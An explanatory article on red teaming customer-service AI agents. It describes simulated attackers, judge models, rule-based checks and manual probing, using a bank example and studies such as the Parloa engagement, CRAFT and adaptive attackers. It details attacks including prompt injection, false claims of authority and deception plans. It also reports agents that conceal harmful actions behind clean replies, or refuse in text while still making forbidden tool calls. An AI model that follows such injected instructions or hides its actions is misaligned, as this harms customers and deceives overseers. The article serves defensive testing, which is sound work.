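# Red teaming deployed AI agents with simulation, judge models, rule-based checks and manual probing

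## What is being tested, and the four methods

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it under controlled conditions to find out how it fails before someone malicious does. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) distinguishes manual red teaming, where people write the hostile inputs, from automated red teaming, where AI models or templates generate them and a classifier may grade the outputs. The two can be combined. The paper also distinguishes an AI model, which is the trained algorithm, from an AI system, which is one or more models together with the data, software and interfaces around them. A company that offers an AI agent to its customers has to test the system, because the harm a model can do depends on what the product allows it to do.

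### An agent that can act

A bank's customer-service agent might have three tools. One checks a caller's identity against the bank's records, one reads an account balance, and one submits a payment. When a customer asks for their balance, the language model inside the agent writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments such as an account number. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result, and the model then writes a reply. The agent under test consists of the model, its instructions, the tools and this software. The bank also has a policy, a set of written rules for what the agent may say and do. The policy forbids giving a balance before a successful identity check, submitting a payment without the customer's explicit confirmation, and giving investment advice. For each conversation, the software keeps a trace, a full record of the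 messages, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results.

Failures can do more harm when an agent has tools. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agent systems as "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments", in a request for information that MeriTalk reported. Someone who manipulates the bank's agent may get it to pay a stranger, whereas a chatbot manipulated in the same way would produce bad text. The offending tool call can look just like a legitimate one, since the tool exists to make payments. It is a violation only because the agent skipped the identity check several steps earlier.

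The reply to the customer may give no sign of trouble either. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any hint of it out of the final reply. In one scenario, attackers tried to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and then give its user an ordinary-looking summary of the inbox. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, with at least one success against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable. It carried out the harmful action roughly 16% of the time, and in about half of those cases its reply also passed as clean. The attackers had the unusual advantages of seeing the conversation beforehand and knowing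 which tool call to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Still, a tester who reads only the replies would miss these concealed failures on any model, which is the practical reason for keeping traces.

Ordinary functional testing rarely catches any of this. A functional test pairs an expected input with a correct output. For example, the customer gives the right date of birth and asks for the balance, and the agent reads out the right number. An agent can pass a thousand such tests and still read out balances to anyone who claims to be a branch manager, because no cooperative customer makes that claim. Language models can also produce different outputs from identical inputs, so an agent that resists a hostile message once may comply with the same message on the next run.

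### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Many attacks on agents use prompt injection, which means giving the agent hostile instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types them, for instance by telling the bank's agent that its usual rules no longer apply. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page, an uploaded document or the reference line of an incoming payment. The user may well be the victim of an indirect injection and may never see the instructions.

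CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) uses the term agent hijacking for indirect injection that leads an agent into unintended, harmful actions. It traces the weakness to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a firm boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The agent's model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted data as one combined input, so an attacker can write data that works as an instruction.

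A red team also needs to test attacks that don't inject instructions, such as a caller lying about who they are or insisting that the bank promised a refund last week.

### The four methods

In simulation, a second language model, called the simulated attacker, plays a hostile customer or writes a hostile document hundreds or thousands of times. It works from an attack scenario, a reusable description of who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, and which details (the name, the state of the account, the cover story) vary between runs. Running this many tests helps catch rare failures. A person testing for an afternoon will probably miss a failure that occurs in one conversation out of several hundred.

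A judge model is a language model that evaluates the trace against a rubric, a set of written criteria. It returns a verdict, often with an explanation, and takes no part in the conversation. Testers use it for questions of meaning, such as whether a friendly remark about savings bonds amounted to investment advice.

A deterministic check is a coded rule that always gives the same verdict on the same trace. One rule might look for a balance lookup that comes before a successful identity check, and another might search the agent's replies for a full card number. Such rules suit hard invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every conversation. A single violation of one is a critical finding, however good the agent's average results are.

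In manual probing, a human expert talks directly with the agent. The tester adapts to each reply, drops an approach that isn't working, and follows up on anything odd. Deutsch's *Red teaming conversational AI agents* (2026) describes how Parloa, which sells customer-service agents, uses all four methods in a single engagement.

### Producing attacks and scoring them

These methods do two different jobs. Simulation and manual probing produce attacks. Judge models and deterministic checks score what happened. Either producer can work with either scorer, which gives four combinations:

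| | Judge model scores the trace | Deterministic check scores the trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated attacker produces the attack** | In 500 conversations a simulated customer insists on a fee waiver that does not exist; the judge decides whether the agent agreed to it. | In 500 conversations a simulated caller asks for a balance without proving identity; a rule flags any balance lookup before a successful check. |
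| **Human tester produces the attack** | A tester spends twenty turns building rapport and then asks where to put an inheritance; the judge decides whether the agent gave investment advice. | A tester poses as a supervisor and presses for an urgent transfer; a rule flags any payment call without the customer's recorded confirmation. |

Distinguishing the attacks from the scoring matters most when a test finds no violations. The agent may be secure, the attacks may have been weak, or the scorer may have missed real violations, and running more attacks will not fix a poor scorer. A single test can also combine several methods. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, people wrote the attacks. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program compared the agent's actions with the target action, and a judge model graded the visible reply from 0 to 10 against criteria such as concealment.

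Human reviewers can also do the scoring, but they disagree more than one might expect. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers reread 1,000 attack transcripts and rate each attack's success on the same five-point scale the attackers had used to rate themselves. Agreement among the four ratings, three from reviewers and one from the attacker, had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49. The wording of the question surely contributed to the disagreement, since the study left "harmful" undefined and asked whether the assistant had said "something bad". A bank's policy gives reviewers a more specific standard. Even so, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) advise distinguishing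 the true criterion from the scorer. For a company policy, the true criterion can be pictured as an expert's ruling on whether a response broke the policy. The scorer, which may be a person, a text match or a model, only approximates that ruling.

The division of labour dates from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (February 2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues described a procedure in which one language model writes test questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Half a million machine-written questions drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%) from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. For the classifier they suggested either a trained model or a short program that looks for social security numbers, and they offered the procedure as a complement to manual testing. Later in 2022 Ganguli and colleagues published 38,961 attacks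 by 324 crowdworkers, scored by the attackers themselves and by a model trained on human choices between pairs of replies. In 2023 researchers began using general-purpose language models to score replies against written criteria. MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions from that year, used such a judge to grade ordinary chatbot answers, and red teams took up the technique. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), 35 used a judge model, 14 matched refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination.

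### How a scorer can be wrong

A scorer's sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean conversations it passes. A scorer can do well on one and badly on the other, and overall accuracy does not show which.

A deterministic rule can still be wrong, and it repeats the same errors every time. Wan and colleagues took 1,040 responses that two older open-weight models had given under attack, had one author label them by hand, and ran eight automated scorers over the same text. The author labeled 48 responses as successful attacks. One scorer was a rule of this kind, which counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. It missed 7 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 27 of the other 992, for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. Because so few attacks had succeeded, 27 of the rule's 68 flags were false despite its high specificity.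 A trained classifier from a benchmark named HarmBench missed 21 and wrongly flagged 6, for a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity above 99%.

An attack's reported success rate depends on the scorer. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the HarmBench classifier gave a success rate of 1.9%, OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 7.7%, and hand labels gave 5.0%. Wan and colleagues note that the hand labels came from one person and are a reference point, not ground truth. But because the two classifiers gave different rates on the same responses, at least one of them must be wrong.

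### Attack success rate, per attempt and per scenario

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieved their goal. The term is ambiguous unless the denominator is stated, because it can mean the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

Suppose a team runs ten scenarios against the bank's agent, a hundred attempts each, and eight attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 0.8%, however the successes are spread across scenarios. If all eight come from the scenario with the false branch manager, the rate per scenario (the share of scenarios with at least one success) is 10%, and the bank has one weakness to fix. If they come from eight different scenarios, the rate per scenario is 80%, and the agent leaks occasionally in most scenarios.

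Gaps this large occur in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios.

Repetition explains much of the gap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that this chance is about 98% when p = 1% and k = 392. They chose 392 because of a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score came from the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, and the second from a single response to each. The comparison therefore could not show which method was better.

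Real attempts do not follow the formula closely, because some goals are much harder to reach than others. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have raised the average to nearly 100%. It reached only 80% because success varied widely from task to task, which is also not visible in an average.

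A high success rate per attempt can likewise overstate how many weaknesses a test has found. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacking model to provoke offensive replies as often as possible, its success rate rose above 40%, but it was mostly repeating one question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack privately and see what the agent did before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all conversations and 12.8% of those submitted.

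## Case reports: how a combined test is run

Companies usually keep their red teaming confidential, so there are few public accounts of a combined test on an agent that serves real customers. Deutsch, an applied scientist at Parloa, published one in June 2026. Parloa developed the procedure with one customer and now offers it to all its enterprise customers, in fields such as financial services, insurance and healthcare. An engagement takes a few weeks and tests the agent's instructions, tool use, content controls and handovers to human staff. It does not cover attacks on the network or the underlying platform.

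### The Parloa engagement

Deutsch sorts the risks into five categories. Safety and harm covers requests for things like hate speech or advice on weapons, as well as callers who threaten violence or self-harm, whom most agents must pass to a human. Security, the largest category, includes prompt injection, attempts to extract the agent's instructions or someone's personal data, false claims of authority, and requests for account operations before the identity check. Reliability and accuracy covers callers who confidently state falsehoods, such as an invented 90-day grace period, and tools that return errors or nothing. Business and brand covers insults to competitors, unsafe investment or medical advice, and improper pressure on customers who owe money.

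For bias and fairness, testers run pairs of conversations that differ only in what the customer's name or manner implies about gender, ethnicity, age or religion. A biased reply may look acceptable until someone compares it with the other reply in the pair.

For anything that involves money, identity or sensitive data, the team also writes a short list of hard invariants. Deutsch gives four typical ones. The agent must not disclose account details until the caller passes an identity check. It must not submit a payment or change an account until it has verified the customer, confirmed eligibility and the chosen option, validated the details and received explicit confirmation in the same session. It must escalate when a caller uses up the permitted attempts. It must never reveal a full card or Social Security number.

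The attacks come from a catalogue of scenarios, each with a written briefing and a table of variables. The simulated attacker holds one conversation for each row of the table. A typical engagement uses 30 to 40 scenarios to produce 1,000 to 1,500 or more conversations. Testers write some scenarios by hand to attack a particular control, such as the limit on verification attempts. Parloa generates others automatically from a large dataset of real multi-turn attacks. The generated scenarios give the simulated attacker instructions for each phase of the attack, which it adapts to the agent's replies, and are meant to cover attack patterns that Parloa's staff did not design.

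Testers arrange the scenarios for the agent's main workflows on a grid. The scenarios vary by how the caller tries to prove identity and whether the details match, the state of the account (past due or current, payment scheduled or not, automatic payment on or off), and the action the caller wants and whether the customer is eligible for it. If failures cluster where the identity details don't match, the team looks at the verification step. If they cluster around scheduled payments, the fault is probably in the payment logic. The grid grows quickly. Two verification methods with two outcomes each, eight account states and three action outcomes already make 96 cells, so 1,200 conversations would average about a dozen per cell, or fewer if some scenarios fall outside the grid.

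Deterministic checks and judge models then score the conversations. Each judge rubric covers one metric, such as factual accuracy or brand compliance, and the verdict is pass or fail. The team revises the judge's instructions during the engagement as it reviews false positives and false negatives. For any failed conversation, an analyst can read what the agent did and why the judge failed it.

Manual probing follows this automated phase. The tester focuses on areas where the automated runs revealed weaknesses and on attacks that need some imagination, such as social engineering over many turns.

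The customer receives a report that rates the severity of each finding. Acting before identity verification is rated critical, a successful prompt injection high, a hallucination medium, and a clumsy reply low. The report also gives each finding a priority, from immediate fix to later quality improvement. It then recommends approving the agent, approving it with conditions, or not approving it. After the operator makes fixes, Parloa runs the same attacks again and reports what changed, including anything that got worse.

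### Rules before judges

Deutsch's principle for dividing the scoring is "Anything that can be expressed as a rule should be a rule". A rule takes almost no compute to run, and anyone who can read the code can see why a conversation failed. Judge models make mistakes that are harder to predict. Even a judge that caught 95% of violations would miss one early balance disclosure in twenty, which is too many for a bank that can't tolerate any.

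Whether a rule can check an invariant depends on what the trace records. The invariant on payments requires explicit confirmation from the customer. If the customer confirms in conversation, a judge model has to decide whether "I suppose so" counts as explicit. If the software instead asks the customer to press a key and records the result, a rule can look for the key press before the payment call. An operator can therefore change how the agent works so that rules can check some requirements that would otherwise need a judge model.

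Following this principle means that someone must write rules for each agent's tools and keep them up to date. Some toolkits avoid this work. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a guide to one of them, describes scoring each attack with a judge model and listing the conversations in which the attack succeeded. Parloa doesn't always keep rule results and judge scores apart either. It feeds both into a single statistical model when it compares two versions of an agent. That makes sense for comparing overall quality, but a combined score could hide the one conversation in which the agent leaked a balance.

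### A caller who claims to be a supervisor

This example uses the bank's agent from the previous section, with invented numbers, to show how the methods fit together. In the scenario, a caller claims to be a supervisor at the bank, says a customer is waiting, and asks for that customer's balance without completing the identity check. The attack succeeds if the agent discloses the balance or even looks it up.

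The testers vary three things. The caller claims to be a branch supervisor, a compliance officer or a police officer. When the agent asks for identity details, the caller refuses, gives details that match nobody, or gives a real customer's name with the wrong date of birth. The account is past due or current, with or without a scheduled payment. Three roles, three responses to the identity check and four account states make 36 conversations, in line with Parloa's average. Each role appears in twelve conversations, so the testers have a fair chance of noticing if the agent gives in mainly to callers who claim to be compliance officers.

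A deterministic check reads each trace from the beginning and marks the conversation as a violation if a balance lookup appears before any identity check has returned a match, regardless of the caller's rank or story. Another check searches the agent's replies for amounts of money given before a successful identity check.

The judge model grades the rest on three rubrics: whether the agent treated the caller's rank as a reason to make an exception, whether it revealed how the bank verifies people, and whether it stayed polite and offered a legitimate alternative, such as a transfer to a human.

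Suppose the agent looks up the balance too early in two of the 36 conversations, both with someone claiming to be a compliance officer. The rule flags both, and they are critical findings. The judge marks three more conversations as failures because the agent withholds the balance but explains which details the identity check compares.

A human tester now knows that rank has some effect on the agent. The tester tries raising the subject only after several minutes of routine questions, and asking whether the account is overdue instead of asking for the amount. Neither works. Then the tester passes the identity check as the holder of a test account and, posing as a supervisor, asks about a second customer. The agent looks up the second customer's balance and reads it out. The rule passes the conversation because an identity check succeeded earlier. The rule's author had not considered that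 a caller with one valid identity might give someone else's account number.

### When the rule and the judge disagree

Five versions of the original supervisor call show where the two scorers agree and where they can part:

| What the agent does | Rule on the order of calls | Judge | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and offers the identity check | Pass | Pass | Clean |
| Looks up the balance and reads it out | Fail | Fail | Violation |
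| Makes no lookup, but describes the balance in words | Pass | Should fail | Violation |
| Looks up the balance, then politely refuses to disclose it | Fail | May pass | Violation |
| Looks up the balance after the caller proved their identity on the keypad, in a separate system | Fail | Pass | Clean |

The third conversation can happen if the bank's software recognises the customer's phone number and loads an account summary into the model's input when the call begins. The agent then has the balance without looking it up. If it says the account holds "a little over four thousand", it breaks the invariant against early disclosure, but a rule that checks for forbidden lookups won't detect this, and neither will a search for digits. Deutsch says only that Parloa checks invariants deterministically "wherever possible". Here, a rule can check part of the invariant, and a judge has to check the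 rest.

In the fourth conversation, the agent takes an unacceptable action despite giving an acceptable reply. Several research groups reported this pattern in 2026. *Mind the GAP* (2026) uses the term "GAP" for a written refusal that coexists with a forbidden tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusals in chat were a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, the model made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found refusals alongside tool calls in open-weight models too, and warns deployers that a written refusal "cannot certify that the call was withheld".

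Deutsch's rule counts any account-data call before verification as a violation, which seems right even though no customer data left the bank in the fourth conversation. The balance is now part of the text the model works from, and the caller's next message may get the model to reveal it. If the tool had made a payment, the money would have gone before the model refused.

A judge's ability to catch the early lookup depends on whether it sees the agent's tool calls. Deutsch says the judge receives the conversation transcript but doesn't specify whether that includes them. Parloa also tells the judge to pass automatically when a guardrail (a filter outside the model) has supplied a fixed refusal, since the agent didn't write it. That is reasonable for scoring the wording, but a guardrail could step in after the agent had already made the forbidden call. The automatic pass would then be wrong,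 and only the rule would catch the violation.

So a judge's pass shouldn't override a rule's failure on a hard invariant. The fifth conversation is a false alarm, and the way to fix it is to make the rule also read the keypad system's records. An analyst who dismisses such failures instead of fixing the rule will eventually dismiss a real one.

### From a manual finding to a regression test

When a tester finds a new kind of failure, Parloa adds a scenario for it to the retest and to the catalogue it uses for future customers. This takes more work than copying the tester's conversation, because someone has to decide which parts of it mattered. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which compares instructions for human and automated red teamers, notes that people record findings in flexible formats, while automated pipelines depend on structured ones.

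The tester would repeat the call about a second customer without claiming to be a supervisor. If the attack still works, the claim was irrelevant, and any verified customer can hear any other customer's balance. That is a much worse weakness, and the new scenario should test it directly. Its table might vary whether the caller claims a rank, what reason they give for asking about the second account, and how many ordinary requests come first.

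The finding also calls for a better rule. Deutsch mentions only the new scenario, but his principle supports changing the rule too. The old rule required only that some identity check had succeeded, while the new one requires each account lookup to come after an identity check that matched the same account. A team that has kept its traces can run the new rule over all its old conversations without making any new attacks, and may find violations that the old rule missed. The balance described in words is harder to catch with a rule, but it could become a line in the judge's rubric and a test case for checking the judge.

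Then the operator fixes the agent. Deutsch says that stronger instructions can prevent many injection failures, though he gives no figures. He also suggests tightening the logic between tools. The bank's software could reject a balance lookup for any account the caller hasn't verified, whatever the model wrote. The agent might still attempt the lookup and receive an error, so the rule-based check should count blocked attempts separately from completed lookups.

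The retest uses the same briefings and variables, but the conversations won't match word for word, because the simulated attacker responds to what the agent says. The agent can also pass by chance. If it fails on average once in 36 conversations, a rerun of 36 will show no failure about 36% of the time even when nobody has fixed anything. An operator can also write instructions that stop the known attacks but few others. Including some new variations in the retest would help to expose this.

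*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar loop, which starts with defining the attacker, continues with automated attacks, human attacks and a review of the traces, and ends with regression tests that every new deployment must pass. Saving labour matters to companies. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that red teaming in industry competes for time within product release cycles, and a team short of time can rerun a scenario more easily than it can bring back an expert.

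### Other ways of dividing the work

Parloa sends in its human testers after the automated attacks, but OpenAI's 2024 procedure, as Ahmad and colleagues describe it, often starts with people. Outside experts explore a system, and staff then decide whether each troubling example falls under an existing policy and violates it, or whether the company needs a new policy. The experts' inputs can then seed an automated test. When testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in areas such as misleading images and self-harm, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write more requests based on theirs. A GPT-4-based classifier then checked whether the language model in front of the image generator refused or adequately rewrote the requests that broke policy.

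People can also notice failures that nobody has written a test for. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then built an evaluation to detect departures from the preset voices. Ahmad and colleagues value human testing most for new kinds of systems that don't yet have reliable benchmarks. By contrast, Parloa tests one customer-service agent after another and has a catalogue from earlier engagements, so it has good reason to start with automation.

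The balance between people and automation has shifted since then. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) said that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that didn't work. It proposed using a capable model to generate goals and training a separate attacker to reach them, with rewards for success and for differing from earlier attacks. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained against models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI says GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect prompt injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers.

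OpenAI also tests finished products. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attacks to look for weaknesses in its browser agent so that engineers can patch them. OpenAI's separate account of its work with US and UK government institutes describes outside teams testing the security of its products end to end and giving quick feedback to the engineers who fix the faults.

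*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers the most products of any report here, drawing on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. As the work grew, the team added automated support to what had been fully manual testing. The team found that judge models can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where it wants human experts. It also recommends break-fix cycles, which are repeated rounds of attack and repair. Parloa's engagement, which included a single retest, resembles one round of such a cycle.

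Microsoft's experience only partly applies to tool-using agents. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, applications and features made up 45% of what the team tested, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that Microsoft's open-source attack tool, PyRIT, doesn't natively model an agent's state, permissions or tool execution. A bank could use PyRIT to generate supervisor calls, but would need its own software to check for early balance lookups.

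*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a more unusual arrangement, with nearly all the human work at the beginning. Experts define the risks, the scoring rules and any specialised attacks before testing starts. Automated attackers then hold the conversations. Several judge models with different personas score each trace, and serious disagreement among them triggers another vote. Bousetouane, who works at the company behind the tool, argues that human review of every trace is too slow and expensive to repeat for each release. That is probably true, but Parloa's experts don't review every trace. They probe the agent after seeing the first results, which is how the tester in the example found the second-customer failure. If experts had been involved only at the beginning, someone would have had to think of that attack in advance, or an automated attacker would have had to come across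 it.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of attacks on language models. One described scoring attacks in three steps, "first using a machine, then using rules, and finally using human eyes". He traced this approach to a research competition. Parloa's principle would put the rules before the machine. Another interviewee used three automated evaluators, hoping each would make up for the others' mistakes. A third complained that people adopt judge models without first testing whether they suit the task. Manual scoring wasn't realistic for everyone. For example, one interviewee had run a competition that produced more than two million interactions.

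We can learn little from these interviews about how companies test deployed agents. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited took part. Nineteen worked on single-turn attacks, but the supervisor's call is a conversation, as is most of a service agent's work. None of the interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, whereas a bank's red team would need at least someone who knows the bank's rules.

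### How strong the evidence is

Deutsch explains clearly what Parloa does, but gives almost no evidence of how well it works. He publishes no failure rates, before or after fixes. He says that Parloa reviews its judges' false positives and false negatives, but not how many it finds. He also doesn't say how many problems each method found, so a reader can't tell whether the manual phase finds most of the serious ones or hardly any. He claims that hundreds to thousands of conversations give the statistical power to detect even rare failures, but doesn't say how rare.

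Parloa also has an interest in the result, because it sells the platform its customers' agents run on, and a long list of failures would reflect badly on that product. It runs the tests on the same platform and recommends whether an agent should go live. Running the tests itself has practical advantages, since an outside tester might struggle to get full traces. OpenAI confirms in a customer story that Parloa simulates customer conversations before launch and scores them with judge models and deterministic rules. But OpenAI supplies models to Parloa, so the story is marketing for both companies, and it gives no error rates for the scoring.

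*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports on a system that ran 674 attacks in 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85%. The target was a model, not a deployed agent with a company's tools and policy, so the results leave open how such an agent would perform. The platform itself classified 232 findings as critical, so the severity figures depend on the accuracy of that automatic classification.

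The coverage of Parloa's grid is uncertain too. A team can fill every cell and still miss a failure that depends on something outside the grid, as the second-customer call did. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measures coverage by enumerating situations in which an agent's sequence of tool calls would be unsafe, then estimating what share of them a test set reaches. It deals with ordinary or ambiguous requests, not malicious callers, so its method wouldn't transfer directly to Parloa's attacks.

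Coverage matters most when a test finds nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that failing to find risks doesn't show that the risks are low, especially when the red team had limited access or resources. It adds that results can depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. These limits all apply to Parloa's recommendation to approve an agent.

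Some of the missing evidence probably exists already. Each customer report includes an appendix on grid coverage and a section on what the human testers found that the automated suite missed. Parloa could add up those findings across its engagements and publish the totals without naming customers.

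## Experiments with simulated attackers

Parloa generates conversations by running a simulated attacker against the agent under test. The attacker model receives a goal, such as learning a customer's balance without passing the identity check, and a persona, such as a compliance officer in a hurry. It then writes an opening message. The agent replies, perhaps after making tool calls, and the attacker decides whether to press the same point, change its story or try another route. The conversation continues until a scorer detects a success, the attacker gives up or the exchange reaches a turn limit.

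The results depend partly on the turn limit and on what the attacker can see. Published experiments set limits from eight to 30 turns, and cutting conversations short can only lower an attacker's success rate. Testers may show the attacker things a real caller would never see, such as the agent's tool calls or the scorer's verdict.

Some simulated attackers follow a fixed script, sending the same messages in the same order whatever the agent replies. A script needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but if the agent asks for a date of birth, the next message may not answer the question. An adaptive attacker changes its approach based on the agent's replies, either within one conversation or by studying failed conversations before starting a new one. Developers can also train an attacker, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks so that the model becomes more likely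 to write similar ones.

### From simulated customers to simulated attackers

The usual set-up comes from tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024 to test whether agents could serve customers while following company rules. A language model plays an airline or retail customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. After the conversation, a program compares the agent's tool calls with those a correct solution requires. Nakash, Kour and colleagues point out in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) that tau-bench's customers have no strategy for getting around the rules.

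Nakash and colleagues at IBM turned tau-bench into a security test. They ran its airline tasks with an agent told to ignore the policy, then looked for tool calls that a rule-abiding agent would not have made, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. After checking these by hand, they kept 20 of the 50 tasks. For the retail tasks, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, which gave them 30 more tasks. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action, so it fails if the agent gets confused and does nothing.

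Their attacker, CRAFT, divides the work among four modules. The first reads the policy and picks out the passages that bear on the request. The second plans a deception, such as a false claim to have bought insurance. The third lists true facts that the caller should avoid mentioning, such as the ticket's fare class. The fourth holds the conversation and adjusts to the agent's replies. Nakash and colleagues compared CRAFT with simpler attackers on the airline scenarios, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both attacker and agent:

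| Attacker | Success per attempt | Scenarios with a success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85% |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65% |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 70% |
| Persistent repetition | 47.5% | 65% |
| Ordinary customer with a forbidden request | 42.5% | 60% |
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak | 35.0% | 50% |

Each rate comes from 80 conversations, so emotional appeals succeeded in only two more conversations than repetition. CRAFT succeeded in 16 more than emotional appeals, which is stronger evidence of a difference, although there were only 20 scenarios. The ordinary customer got the forbidden action 34 times without any tactics, which suggests testing plain requests before more elaborate attacks. The jailbreak succeeded less often than plain requests, possibly because it revealed malicious intent. Nakash and colleagues observe that an agent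 which recognises such intent usually blocks the attack.

CRAFT's success rate fell from 70% to 55% without the module that reads the policy, and to about 47% without the one that plans the deception. Removing the list of facts to avoid lowered the rate by only 2.5 percentage points, or two conversations, which is weak support for the paper's claim that strategic omission is important.

The retail scenarios are closer to the bank's identity check. In these, CRAFT succeeded in only 2.5% of attempts against GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, better illustrates what a team can miss by testing only with a weak attacker. The ordinary customer failed in all 120 conversations with it, while CRAFT succeeded in 16.7% of attempts and in a third of the scenarios.

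CRAFT had the complete policy, which a company can easily supply when it tests its own agent. A real caller may know only the published parts, so these rates apply to an unusually well-informed customer.

### Learning from failed attempts

CRAFT doesn't learn from one conversation to the next. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured what an attacker gains from such learning. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which the agent does a job such as assessing vendors or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds to make the agent produce a forbidden output. It remembers its earlier messages, the agent's responses and the scorer's feedback. The agent starts each round in a new session, with no memory of earlier rounds.

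Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and agent in 945 contests. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the rates reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%; the difference matches 13 contests that the full paper doesn't count as successes.) Across all three agents, the rate was 9.0% after ten rounds and 11.4% after 15. It was still rising when the contests stopped, so the 15-round rate isn't an upper limit.

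Fifteen rounds give an attacker more chances as well as more information, and the extra chances alone could raise its success rate. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with an attacker that had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see what had happened in earlier ones. It won none of 36 contests, while the attacker with memory won 13. With so few contests, the true success rate without memory could be as high as about 10%, which is still well below the rate with memory.

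Giving the agent a memory had the opposite effect. In another experiment on three scenarios, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the agent started afresh each round and 17 of 54 when it could see the earlier rounds. A bank's agent that keeps no record of previous calls is in the weaker position, because someone can ring it fifteen times and learn from each refusal without being recognised. Unconnected simulated calls won't test this, however long each one is.

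Jain and colleagues also show that a fixed script is a poor substitute for an adaptive attacker. They replayed the exact messages from 62 successful contests three times against each of three models. The replays worked 67% of the time against the model that the messages had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time against the other two. Success against a different model depended heavily on which model the messages had first beaten. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A saved attack is therefore a useful regression test for the agent it originally beat, but it loses much of its value when the operator changes the underlying model.

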